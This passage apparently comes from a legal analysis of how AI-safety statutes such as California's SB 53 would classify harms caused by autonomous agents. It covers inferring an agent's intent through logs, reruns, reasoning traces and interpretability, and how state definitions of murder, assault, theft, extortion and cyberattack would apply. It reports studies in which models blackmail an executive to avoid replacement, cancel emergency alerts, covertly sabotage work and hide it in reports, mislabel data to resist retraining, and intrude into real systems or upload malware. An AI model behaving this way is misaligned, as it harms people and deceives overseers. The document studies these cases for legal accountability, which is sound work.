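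Comparing the agent to a human employee can also be too lenient. Suppose the register was out of date, but the agent also had access to live meter readings showing that all twelve homes were using electricity. No employee could be expected to study thousands of readings over a weekend, but the agent could do it in seconds. O'Keefe and colleagues propose comparing the agent to a human with the same information and abilities, who would have no excuse for not checking the readings.

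Another option is to compare the agent with similar models. If nine comparable agents would have checked the readings and this one didn't, something was wrong with it that its developer could probably have fixed. Courts examine a product's design in a similar way, by asking whether a safer alternative was available. This test would also become stricter as models improve, without a change in the law.

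A standard based entirely on other models fails if all comparable models are careless. If none of them checked whether a building was occupied, the agent that killed 60 people would have been as careful as the rest and so wouldn't count as negligent. There may also be only a few comparable models, all from companies that copy one another's methods. The standard would then let those companies decide how much care to require of themselves.

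The best standard would probably require a model to do at least what a human professional would do, and more where the model can reliably do better. An agent shouldn't be excused for lacking common sense that any employee would have, and one that can check every meter should have to do so before it cuts off a care home. Developers could find out what their models can reliably do from the tests they already run before release.

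Under SB 53, the choice of standard will rarely decide whether deaths count, because careless killing is usually manslaughter at most. The choice would have mattered much more under the broader wording of SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. If the utility's agent never considered who was in the buildings, the deaths could have counted under that wording, but they probably don't count as murder under SB 53.

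## What can show that a model meant or foresaw a harm

To infer a model's aims and beliefs as it would a human suspect's, a court needs evidence that separates a deliberate killing from a careless one. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts routinely rely on patterns of conduct to judge humans, on the theory that people usually intend the natural and probable consequences of what they do. That theory is less reliable for AI agents, but an investigator may also have pages of the agent's written reasoning and may be able to put the same model back in the same situation a hundred times, which is impossible with a human suspect.

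### Instructions and the action log

In the care-home example, where a utility's agent cuts off twelve homes and 60 residents die, an investigator would start with the agent's instructions and the log of its actions. The instructions show the agent's goal and the warnings it received. If the utility had told it never to disconnect anyone on the medical register, and it read the register and cut those people off anyway, ignorance would be a poor explanation. The log shows what the agent looked up and in what order. If it searched for residents on oxygen and disconnected them first, it would seem to have wanted them dead. Cutting off the twelve most expensive accounts wouldn't suggest that. If the agent altered the records afterwards, that would suggest, as it does with humans, that it recognized its operator would object.

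Alarming conduct can have an innocent explanation, though, and the essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten such cases. In one, testers slipped fake defamatory material about Anthropic into search results, and Claude Opus 4.5 made up other results instead. This looked like deception, but the model had taken the material for a kind of attack it had been trained to ignore. A log of that session would show the false statement but not the reason for it. *Model Incrimination*, which studies suspicious conduct in six test environments, also starts from the premise that behavior alone can't establish bad intent.

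### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, is the best-known attempt to find out whether models would choose to harm someone. It tested 16 models from several developers, each playing "Alex", an agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, and nobody told it to threaten anyone. The emails showed that the company was changing direction, that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to replace Alex with a system that had opposing goals, and that Johnson was having an affair.

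Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Johnson in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. GPT-4o's rate was much lower, at 15%, and Llama 4 Maverick's was zero until the researchers added to the prompt.

The control runs are better evidence of intent than the headline rates. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, although Alex could still read about the affair. When they kept only the threat of replacement, Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to about zero, so the two models apparently had different reasons for sending similar threats.

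Many models also named the harm before acting. Grok 3 Beta called using the affair "risky and unethical", then argued that it might be the most effective option. In a more extreme version, Johnson was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to the emergency services. The prompt included a warning that canceling it could endanger people. DeepSeek-R1 canceled the alert in 94% of runs, Opus 4 in 65% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. GPT-4.5 rarely canceled it, but in one run it wrote that stopping the dispatch was "essential to prevent Kyle's rescue", which would be close to a confession if a human had written it. Anthropic left out any model that canceled more than 1% of alerts when it had no conflict with Johnson, to exclude models that had misunderstood the situation.

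The test was contrived in that the researchers had deliberately closed off the alternatives, for example by making the rest of the board unreachable. Anthropic called the server-room version "extremely contrived" and knew of no such conduct in real use at the time. A model might also have treated the test as a game, so the researchers asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and a test 64.8% of the time. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the "real" runs and 6.5% of the "test" runs.

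This is evidence against the theory that the model threatened Johnson only because it thought he was imaginary. But the researchers relied on what the model wrote about its situation, and they didn't assign the belief at random. Whatever made the model more likely to believe the situation was real in a given run could separately have made it more likely to blackmail him.

### How 2026 models do

Blackmail rates have since fallen to almost zero for some developers' models. *From 8B to Frontier*, a May 2026 study, ran the scenarios on 22 models. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and the Claude 4.6 and 4.7 models blackmailed in 0% to 1% of runs, compared with 95% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 99% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's own evaluation.

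A blackmail rate of zero is hard to interpret because Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scenario as a test in all 100 runs. Training can also fix the tested behavior without fixing much else. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios. In other kinds of situations, it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models, which Anthropic had trained more broadly. A developer therefore couldn't clear its model of a real killing with a good score on the blackmail test.

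Models still cause harm that looks deliberate in newer scenarios. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) put models in charge of a research project they objected to on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. In one run, it wrote "The key, then, is to intervene subtly", and later sent its team a report that left out the interference. If a human employee stated a plan and then concealed carrying it out, that would be strong evidence of intent. The evidence is somewhat weaker here because Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test.

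### Running the scenario again

Investigators can test a motive directly by removing the suspected reason and running the agent repeatedly to see whether it still acts. This is a practical version of the formal test of intention that Ward and colleagues refined.

An investigator could try this on the version of the care-home case in which the utility saves money only because its lifetime payments to residents stop when they die. The formal test would hold the deaths fixed whatever the agent did, which is difficult to stage. It is easier to make the deaths useless:

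1. Restore the agent, its files and its instructions to their state before the disconnections, and run the weekend 100 times in simulation. Suppose it cuts off the homes in 80 runs.
2. Change one fact in the contract, so that the payments continue to each resident's estate after death. Disconnecting the homes would still kill people, but it would no longer save anything.
3. Run the weekend another 100 times. Suppose the agent now cuts off the homes in 5 runs.

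With 100 runs each, the underlying rates are probably between 71% and 87% before the change and between 2% and 11% after it, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop. The agent's choice depended on the deaths being worth money, which is good evidence that it was using them as a means. Prosecutors often show that a defendant had a motive, but they can't show that the defendant would not have acted without it.

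If the count had stayed near 80, the agent probably wasn't acting to save money through the deaths. It might still have known that people would die. To test this, the investigator could add a plain statement that the residents can't survive without power. If the agent then almost always stops, it probably hadn't grasped the danger that night. If it carries on, the result shows that knowing wouldn't have deterred it, but doesn't show that it knew at the time.

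A sentence about estates might also make the agent more careful simply by mentioning death, so the investigator should try a third version that mentions death and estates but still ends the payments when a resident dies. If that version also brings the count down to 5, the first drop proves little. Small changes in wording can have large effects. In an experiment cited in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18% when experimenters removed one instruction, which told the model to consider what the situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that clarifying or modifying a model's instructions affected its misconduct about as much as changing its strategic reasons to misbehave.

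Lynch and colleagues ran a test of this kind by asking models to label transcripts in which another AI had refused its operator's orders, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt warned that developers would use transcripts with that label to train such refusals out of future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the rate fell to 3.3%. The transcripts and the correct answer hadn't changed, so most of Opus's errors were not honest mistakes. For Claude Mythos Preview the rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7%, which suggests that some of its errors had another cause, such as a loose reading of "compliant".

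Investigators have also used reruns after real incidents. In 2026 Anthropic examined four cases in which its models had broken into outside companies' systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In reruns from key moments, the model acted against the company about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real left the rate at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of that activity was only reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero. The model had apparently recognized that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. That belief would matter in a theft case, because a person who honestly believes that the owner has agreed normally does not commit theft.

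Reruns measure what a model tends to do, which may differ from what it did in the incident. Another of the models stopped its attack when it recognized a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from the same point. Reruns can help separate systematic failures from erratic ones, a distinction that *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) applies to model errors in general. But a rare act can still be deliberate. If the utility's agent disconnected the homes in only 2 of 100 reruns, it might still have meant to kill the residents on the weekend of the incident, and evidence of that intent would have to come from that weekend's log and reasoning.

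Investigators also can't rerun an agent unless someone saved its messages and files. Even then, outside services the agent used may have changed, so investigators may need another model to imitate them. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep complete records of unsupervised agents.

### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the utility's agent wrote that the residents would die and the payments would stop, research would support treating that passage as some evidence of purpose, but not as proof.

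*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models followed a hint planted in a question without mentioning it in their reasoning. It also cites evidence that models may keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. But written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to complete the task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by deleting individual steps to see whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks. For most general-purpose models, deleting a step usually did not change the answer.

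It takes several steps to work out which homes to cut off and how the contract treats a death. The agent's reasoning about such a plan is therefore more likely to have affected what it did than a sentence justifying a simple choice.

Admissions also deserve more weight than excuses. If the agent wrote that people would die, it had at least produced that information before acting, whatever drove the decision. An excuse may be a rationalization. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required following a source text. When a source conflicted with what Claude was disposed to say, 65.1% of its reasoning passages justified overriding the source. GPT-4o more often overrode it without mentioning this, so if a model's reasoning doesn't mention something, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't notice it.

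In another incident that Anthropic examined, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, which is a doubtful excuse. Anthropic initially accepted that Claude believed this, but later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

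In the later investigation, separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the same evidence one piece at a time and judged that 79% of it came from real systems. The original reasoning had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of actions. In reruns from just before the model committed to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of runs, rising to 88% when there were stronger signs of a real network. It went ahead about 45% of the time in both cases. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by its original route.

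The reruns fit recklessness fairly well, since the model acknowledged a serious risk and continued at the same rate. They are poor evidence that it wanted to harm outsiders, because it stopped when it was certain the target was real. It is less clear what the model recognized during the incident itself. It once wrote that the repository "smells like the REAL internet" and that attacking a real one would be wrong, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation.

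### Measuring internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numerical activity inside a model as it produces each word. One method trains a second system to describe that activity in plain language. Anthropic applied it to 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning had referred to a simulation. For 44 of them, the description indicated that the environment was real. This could mean that the model had registered a danger it didn't write down. But the second system's descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic considers the result only weakly suggestive.

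*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools on ordinary model behavior. In one case, a model misstated what a piece of code did. It made this error in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. The researchers gave another AI system a transcript and asked it to predict whether an edit like this would change the behavior. Access to the internal measurements didn't improve its predictions. The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never the causal link between them.

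In the care home case, this suggests that internal measurements could help show that the agent had registered the oxygen machines, but would be much less useful for showing that it wanted the residents to die. The tools have done better at finding quirks that researchers deliberately trained into a model, though a real incident is unlikely to involve such an artificial quirk.

Investigators also can't rely on asking the model why it acted. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors that the models don't admit to when asked directly. These models were trained not to confess, so they show that a model can hide its behavior, but not how often models do. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that models have special access to their own motives. A model trained to predict its own behavior did no better than a different model trained on the same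 data about the first model.

### The objection that it is only text

A developer could argue that language models produce plausible text, so a sentence about wanting someone dead is no more evidence of a motive than a line in a novel. This argument has some support. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 treated the blackmail prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found essentially no correlation between what models say they would do and what they do. Kimi K3 never chose to cheat in 200 hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 83 of 120 actual tasks.

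Unlike answers to hypothetical questions, the reasoning a model writes before acting affects what it does next. Anthropic tested this by inserting different sentences into the reasoning of the model that had stopped after recognizing a real company. The model stopped in every rerun when the sentence said that the environment was real, in 14% of reruns when the sentence was neutral, and in none when it said that the environment was simulated.

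This won't be true of every sentence. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work finding that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on blackmail rates, even though self-preservation looks like the obvious motive. Investigators would have to test the passage they want to rely on by removing it and seeing whether the agent still does the same thing.

The story explanation also concerns where a motive came from, and a person who learned to blackmail from films is still a blackmailer. The explanation would help the developer only if the agent had believed the victims were fictional, just as an actor who fires a gun he reasonably believes is a prop hasn't committed murder. The utility's agent had real customer accounts and live controls, so the developer would need some evidence that the agent believed they were fake.

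## What murder, assault, extortion and theft cover in three states

Once investigators have decided what an agent probably knew and wanted, they must compare its conduct with the elements of a particular crime. SB 53 names four crimes but doesn't define them. The natural source for definitions is California's criminal law, including the state's standard jury instructions, which set out what a prosecutor must prove. Some of the same terms have different meanings in the criminal codes of New York and Illinois.

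### Murder

*CALCRIM No. 520. First or Second Degree Murder With Malice Aforethought* (2025), the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction on murder, requires an act that caused a death, a state of mind called malice aforethought, and no lawful excuse or justification. Failing to act counts as an act if the person had a legal duty to act. An agent that monitors a hospital's alarms could meet the conduct element by ignoring one, if a human in that job would have had a duty to respond.

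Despite its everyday meaning, "malice" doesn't require the killer to hate anyone. Express malice means intending to kill unlawfully. Implied malice covers some unintended killings, where the killer deliberately did something highly likely to cause death, knew it was dangerous to human life, and consciously disregarded that danger.

In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court considered how much a killer has to know for a killing to be murder. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two huge dogs, Bane and Hera, in a San Francisco apartment. A vet had warned Knoller in writing that the dogs would be a liability in any household, and they had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. In January 2001, Knoller took Bane through the building without a muzzle, although she wasn't strong enough to control him. Bane killed a neighbor, Diane Whipple, in the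 hallway.

A jury convicted Knoller of murder. The trial judge ordered a new trial because Knoller hadn't known that her conduct was highly likely to kill someone. An appeals court disagreed and held that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court rejected both tests. It held that implied malice requires awareness of endangering another person's life, "no more, and no less", and sent the case back. In 2008 another judge reinstated the murder conviction.

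This distinction could decide the case of the utility's agent that cuts off the care homes. If the agent had worked out that residents on oxygen would almost certainly die, the deaths would count as murder, because a human who acted with that knowledge would have had implied malice. If its notes recorded only that residents would very likely fall in the dark and break bones, the agent knew of the danger of serious injury but not of the danger to life, which falls just short of murder under *Knoller*.

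A human with that state of mind might still be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, which covers killing someone through criminal carelessness. Knoller's husband, who wasn't there when the dog attacked, was convicted of it. Manslaughter isn't on SB 53's list, so a merely careless killing doesn't count as murder, no matter how many people die.

The instruction's notes quote an earlier ruling that a killer doesn't have to know that each victim exists. So if the agent knew that one of the 60 residents depended on oxygen and disregarded that person's life, the deaths of residents it had never heard of could probably count too.

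Section 188 of the California Penal Code makes an exception to the malice requirement for felony murder, so someone who kills while committing certain serious crimes, such as arson or robbery, can be guilty of murder without malice. If an agent deliberately burned down a warehouse and killed 60 people it didn't know were inside, the deaths could count as murder, even though arson isn't one of the four crimes covered in this section.

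### Assault

California has defined assault since 1872 as an attempt to commit a violent injury, but the attacker doesn't have to want to hurt anyone, and nobody has to get hurt. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 915. Simple Assault* (2025) requires that a person deliberately do something that would directly and probably apply force to someone, and have the present ability to apply it. Even a slight touch counts as force if it is harmful or offensive, including a touch made with an object. An agent that can only send email therefore can't commit assault in California by making threats, but an agent that controls vehicles or machinery could commit assault by using them.

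The California Supreme Court defined the mental state required for assault in *People v. Williams* (2001). Lebarron Williams fired what he called a warning shot into the wheel well of a truck while his romantic rival crouched about a foot and a half away. He hit only the truck. The court held that the attacker only has to know facts that would lead a reasonable person to realize that the act would directly and probably apply force to someone. Facts that the attacker should have known but didn't are not enough. The attacker doesn't have to intend an injury or even realize that someone might get hurt.

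The court added that "mere recklessness" is still not enough. But a year later, the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Wright* (2002) described the crime as "a negligent assault". Both descriptions are defensible, because the attacker has to know the facts but doesn't have to draw the obvious conclusion.

Suppose an agent controls a fleet of driverless delivery trucks, and a street festival blocks the usual route. The agent's cameras show it the crowd, but it sends the trucks through anyway to avoid being late, and sixty people die. A human who did this would be guilty of assault, even if they had never considered that a truck might hit anyone. The conduct would narrowly fail the test if the cameras were broken and the only warning was a road-closure notice that the agent never opened. Any competent dispatcher would have read the notice, but the conduct would still fail because the agent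 didn't know about the crowd.

Assault is therefore the easiest of the four crimes to apply to a model. An investigator has to establish what information the agent had registered and that it sent the trucks deliberately, but not whether it appreciated the danger, which is harder to establish. Assault also covers some deaths that would otherwise be only manslaughter, since the crime and the harm don't have to match. It probably doesn't cover the care homes, because cutting off someone's heat and oxygen involves no physical contact with them.

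### Theft

The basic form of theft in California is larceny. According to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1800. Theft by Larceny* (2024), the thief must take someone's property without consent and move it at least slightly. The thief must also intend to deprive the owner of it permanently, or for so long that the owner loses most of its value or enjoyment. The law excuses mistakes much more readily for theft than for assault. A person who actually believes they have a right to the property isn't guilty of theft, even if the belief is unreasonable.

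The thief doesn't have to gain anything. The instruction's notes cite a case in which the defendant intended to destroy the property. That slightly narrows the gap that the fuel depot fire exposed. An agent that burns fuel in its owner's tanks hasn't taken it, but one that pumps the fuel out and dumps it at sea, so that the owner never gets it back, may have committed theft.

An agent can also steal for its user. Suppose a payments company's agent moves $1.2 billion of customers' deposits into the company's account to improve its finances, knowing that the customers haven't agreed. A human employee who made the same transfer would have taken control of the deposits and decided where they went, and wouldn't be innocent just because the employer gained. The same reasoning applies to the agent, though a developer could argue that it took nothing because it never possessed the money and has no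 use for it.

The transfer is harder to call theft when the money belongs to the user and the agent has permission to manage it. The usual crime in that case is embezzlement, the misuse of property that an owner has entrusted to someone. The Judicial Council of California instructs juries that an embezzler must use the property for their "own benefit", a requirement that fits a model poorly. But the notes on larceny cite a ruling that it didn't matter whether an embezzler had benefited personally.

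The California Court of Appeal (2013) reversed the theft conviction of Glenn Neasham, an insurance agent who had sold an elderly woman an annuity that the prosecutor called unsuitable for her age. The jury had received the wrong instruction, and there was no evidence that Neasham had used her money for anyone but her. This reasoning suggests that an AI agent that loses its user's $1.2 billion on terrible investments does not commit theft, because it was still trying to invest the money for the user, but that it may commit theft if it knowingly sends the money to a stranger without permission.

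SB 53's list also expressly includes theft by false pretense. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1804. Theft by False Pretense* (2025) requires that the thief knowingly and intentionally deceive the owner to get the property for themselves or someone else, and that the owner hand it over because they relied on the lie. An agent raising money for an investment fund would meet the test if it reported profits it knew were invented and investors transferred $1.2 billion because of those reports.

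The same report would narrowly fail to qualify if the agent had copied the profits from a spreadsheet it believed was accurate. An agent that makes up the figures to fill a gap, as language models sometimes do, falls between these two cases. Under the instruction, a reckless claim can count as a false pretense if the person had no information that would justify believing it. But the person must still intend to deceive, and proof that the claim was false isn't enough by itself. An agent that believed its own guess probably wouldn't qualify, but one that knew it was guessing and presented the figure as audited might.

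### Extortion

Theft normally happens without the owner's consent, or with consent obtained by lying. In extortion, the victim consents because of force or fear. California's *Penal Code section 518* covers using force or fear to obtain property, anything else of value, or an official act from a public officer. The fear can come from a threat to injure someone, damage property, accuse someone of a crime or expose a secret. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1830. Extortion by Threat or Force* (2025), the offender must intend to use the victim's fear to get consent, and the threat must be the controlling reason the victim consents.

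Suppose a mining company's agent controls the pumps that keep a neighboring company's mine dry. It threatens to flood the mine, in breach of contract, unless the neighbor signs over a mineral deposit worth $1.5 billion, and the neighbor signs. A human who did this would be guilty of extortion. The agent's sincere belief that its company owned the deposit wouldn't change this, because a good-faith claim to property is a defense to theft but not to extortion. The agent's conduct would fall just short of extortion if the pumping contract was about to expire and the agent threatened only not to renew it. That would be hard bargaining, because threatening to do something you have a legal right to do isn't a threat of unlawful injury.

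If the neighbor refuses and the agent floods the mine, the agent has not completed the ordinary form of extortion, because nobody handed anything over. It would have committed attempted extortion, which is a separate crime. But California also has a version of extortion for written threats, which is complete when the offender mails the letter, according to the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1831. Extortion by Threatening Letter*. Since agents make most of their threats in writing, the clause could still cover the flooded mine if a court accepts that the word "extortion" includes this version.

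The threats in Anthropic's blackmail experiment may not count as extortion. The executive the models threatened was not a public officer, so the official-act part of the law doesn't apply, and it isn't clear that keeping an AI system in service is a thing "of value" that he could give it. A demand for money would have met the definition much more clearly.

### The same names in New York and Illinois

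Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws, and that description fits the four crimes. The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois General Assembly's text name the crimes without defining them, and the two states' criminal codes divide much the same conduct in different ways.

| Name in the AI laws | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | Intending to kill, or knowingly endangering life with conscious disregard for it | Intending to kill, or recklessly creating a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to human life | Intending to kill or do great bodily harm, or knowing that either is strongly probable |
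| Assault | Deliberately doing something that would probably and directly apply force to someone | Causing physical injury, usually intentionally or recklessly | Knowingly making someone reasonably expect a battery |
| Extortion | Getting property, something else of value or an official act through force or fear | A form of larceny that requires the victim to hand over property | No general crime of this name; threats can be theft or "intimidation" |
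| Theft | Includes larceny, embezzlement and false pretense | Mostly larceny, which includes false pretenses and extortion | Includes taking control of property without authority, by deception or by threat |

All three states also have some version of felony murder, which the table leaves out.

The care-home agent that expected broken bones but not deaths could be treated differently in each state. In California, its conduct is not murder under *Knoller* and probably not assault. In New York, it isn't murder either, because the agent wasn't aware of a grave risk of death, but it could be assault. Assault there requires an actual injury, which the deaths satisfy, and includes recklessly causing one without touching anybody. In Illinois, the conduct could be murder, because the agent knew that great bodily harm was strongly probable. The Illinois rule resembles the test that the California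 Supreme Court rejected in *Knoller*.

New York may also count the truck crash in which the agent never opened the road-closure notice. Its assault law covers injuring someone through criminal negligence with a dangerous instrument, which can include a truck. California's assault law is much narrower because it requires knowledge of the facts.

In Illinois, assault means making someone expect a battery. Battery itself, which means harming someone or making insulting physical contact, is a separate crime. An agent that drives machinery toward 60 workers who see it coming therefore commits assault, but one that seriously injures 60 people in their sleep commits battery, which isn't on the list. An Illinois court would have good reason to avoid this odd result by giving "assault" its everyday meaning, which includes hitting people.

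New York and Illinois both treat getting property by threats as a kind of theft, which is already on the list, so the states' differences over extortion matter more when an agent demands something other than property. If an agent threatens an official to get a permit, for example, the offense is extortion in California, probably coercion in New York, and intimidation in Illinois.

### Which definition applies across state lines

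SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no geographic limit, so a harm could count even if the developer, the servers and the victims were all in different states. If a Texas company's agent, running on computers in Oregon, killed people in Ohio, SB 53 doesn't specify which state's definition of murder would apply.

Each state's AI law is best read as referring to that state's own crimes. When a legislature names a crime, it usually means the one in its own code. Using the law of the place where people died would also require developers to know every state's criminal code, and foreign codes too. The disadvantage of this reading is that the same event can count in one state and not in another. After the care-home deaths, the developer might report an assault to New York and a murder to Illinois. Both states ask why an incident qualifies, so the two reports would give different reasons.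 California might receive no report under the autonomous-conduct clause.

One could reasonably argue for using California's meanings in all three states, because New York dropped the reference to its own penal law when it adopted California's wording, and phrases such as "theft by false pretense" come from California law. But the amended text doesn't refer to California's Penal Code either, and a New York judge would need more than shared wording to conclude that "assault" excludes most of what New York law defines as assault.

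If a federal bill such as the FRONTIER Act copied the states' list without defining the words, courts would probably give each word a single national meaning. In *United States v. Nardello* (1969), the defendants had threatened to expose men's sexual conduct unless the men paid. Pennsylvania called this blackmail and used "extortion" mainly for crimes by officials. The US Supreme Court held that a federal law on extortion still applied, because Congress was concerned with the kind of conduct, not the state's label for it. In *Taylor v. United States* (1990), the Court gave "burglary" a uniform meaning for similar reasons.

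A federal definition of extortion and theft would be close to California's law. Assault would be less predictable. Federal courts generally count both trying to hit someone and making them fear being hit, but they might not count the reckless injuries that New York does. Unless Congress also overrode the state laws, developers would have four definitions to check instead of three.

### Consent, authority and necessity

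Some defenses are part of the definition of the crime, so they would clearly stop conduct from counting. Acting in lawful self-defense isn't assault, and taking property with the owner's valid consent isn't larceny, although consent is not a defense to murder. In *People v. Davis*, the California Supreme Court described the consent that prevents larceny as free and unconditional. A company that lets an agent manage its cash has agreed to ordinary transfers, but not to the agent sending the cash to an outsider.

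A user's lawful authority works in much the same way. An agent that seizes property under a valid court order doesn't steal it, and an agent that demolishes its user's own building on request commits none of the four crimes. But a user can't give an agent authority the user lacks, so an order to take somebody else's money matters only if it misleads the agent about who is entitled to it. Authority to do a lawful job doesn't excuse every way of doing it. A utility may disconnect customers who don't pay, but that authority wouldn't justify an employee in using a disconnection to kill someone.

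Necessity is more difficult. Suppose an agent opens a dam's floodgates to stop the dam from collapsing onto a town of 10,000 people, knowing that the water will hit a campground, and 60 campers are seriously injured. Deliberately sending the water at them could be assault. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), a defendant would have to prove that there was an emergency, that no adequate legal alternative existed, that the act didn't create a greater danger than it avoided, and that the defendant actually and reasonably believed the act was necessary. The California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Pettway* adds that the defendant must not have substantially contributed to the emergency, so an agent that had let the reservoir overfill might lose the defense.

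Even if the agent met every condition of the necessity defense, its conduct might count in California. Alexi's *What is the legal test for the necessity defense?* quotes a state appeals court as saying that "necessity does not negate any element of the crime" and is a policy decision not to punish. SB 53's test is whether the conduct "would constitute the crime", so a literal reader could conclude that the agent committed an assault, even though a human would not be punished for it. New York's Penal Law, by contrast, describes necessary conduct as "justifiable and not criminal", which would take it outside the clause.

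The better reading is probably that a complete defense stops the conduct from counting in either state. Most people would not say that someone who saved a town by the only available means had committed the crime of assault, and the clause is meant to identify grave wrongs. The literal reading still has some merit, at least for reporting, because state officials would want to know that an unsupervised model had decided to injure 60 people, even if it decided correctly.

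### Which crimes could reach the thresholds

Murder and assault can reach the casualty threshold when an agent controls something that many people depend on or are near, such as a power supply, a chemical plant or a fleet of vehicles. In California, assault might account for more of these cases because it is easier to prove, but only where the agent's act applies force to people.

Theft can plausibly reach $1 billion in a single transaction. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. An agent with access to a large company's payment systems could move a similar sum without breaking in. A theft made up of many small transfers is harder to fit within "a single incident". The notes to California's larceny instruction refer to a rule for takings that are part of one intention and one plan. The AI laws don't mention this rule, but a court could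 use the same idea to treat a million coordinated transfers as one incident.

What a victim hands over would seldom be enough for extortion to reach the threshold. The largest ransomware payment known in 2024, $75 million from one company, was less than a tenth of what SB 53 requires. Few victims could transfer a billion dollars' worth of property before someone intervened. Extortion is more likely to count because of the damage an agent does while making or carrying out a threat, such as shutting down hospitals or destroying a company's data. Much of that damage would count as a cyberattack anyway.

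## Cyberattack and evasion of control: the routes that need no crime

If an agent locks a hospital network to force a payment, the harm can count under SB 53 even if nobody can prove extortion. The law covers an unsupervised cyberattack regardless of what crime a human would have committed by carrying it out. It also covers an incident in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. Neither route uses the human-substitution test, so an investigator does not have to establish malice or intent to steal, or work through the differences among three criminal codes. The investigator still needs to know what "cyberattack" and "evading" mean, and the three state laws define neither word.

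### What counts as a cyberattack

CounselStack's text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's act all define words as ordinary as "property", but not "cyberattack". (They define property as "tangible or intangible", so destroyed data can probably count toward the $1 billion.)

Computer-crime law is an obvious place to look for a definition. Section 502 of California's Penal Code makes it an offense to knowingly enter a computer system without permission, even if the intruder changes nothing. The law also covers some insiders whose jobs give them access. Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco, refused in 2008 to hand over the passwords to the city's network, and a state appeals court upheld his conviction for locking the city out.

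The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act treats insiders who only look at data more leniently than those who do damage. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to search a license-plate database. The US Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorized access, because his job entitled him to use the database. Michael Thomas had permission to use his employer's computer system but not to damage it, and in 2017 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction for deleting more than 600 files before he quit.

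Technical and everyday definitions depend more on the attacker's aim. A US government cybersecurity glossary describes an attack as aiming to disrupt, disable, destroy or maliciously control computers, or to corrupt or steal data. Merriam-Webster requires both an attempt to gain illegal access and an intent to cause harm. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the amended RAISE Act, already uses a much broader term, "cybersecurity event", in its rules for financial companies. The term includes any attempt to enter a system without authorization, or to disrupt or misuse it.

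Two cases show how much the choice matters. In one, an agent enters a hospital's network without permission, reads some files and changes nothing. The hospital can't tell what the agent touched, so it shuts down its systems, and 60 patients suffer serious injuries. In the other, a bank gives an agent an administrator's password for maintenance, and the agent deliberately destroys records worth more than $1 billion.

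| Possible meaning | Entering the hospital network without damaging it | Destroying the bank's records with a valid password |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 502 | Yes | Yes, if the agent knew it had no permission to delete them |
| Federal computer-crime law | Yes, because the agent obtained information | Yes, if it intended damage that nobody had authorized |
| US government glossary | Only if it was trying to steal data or interfere with the network | Yes |
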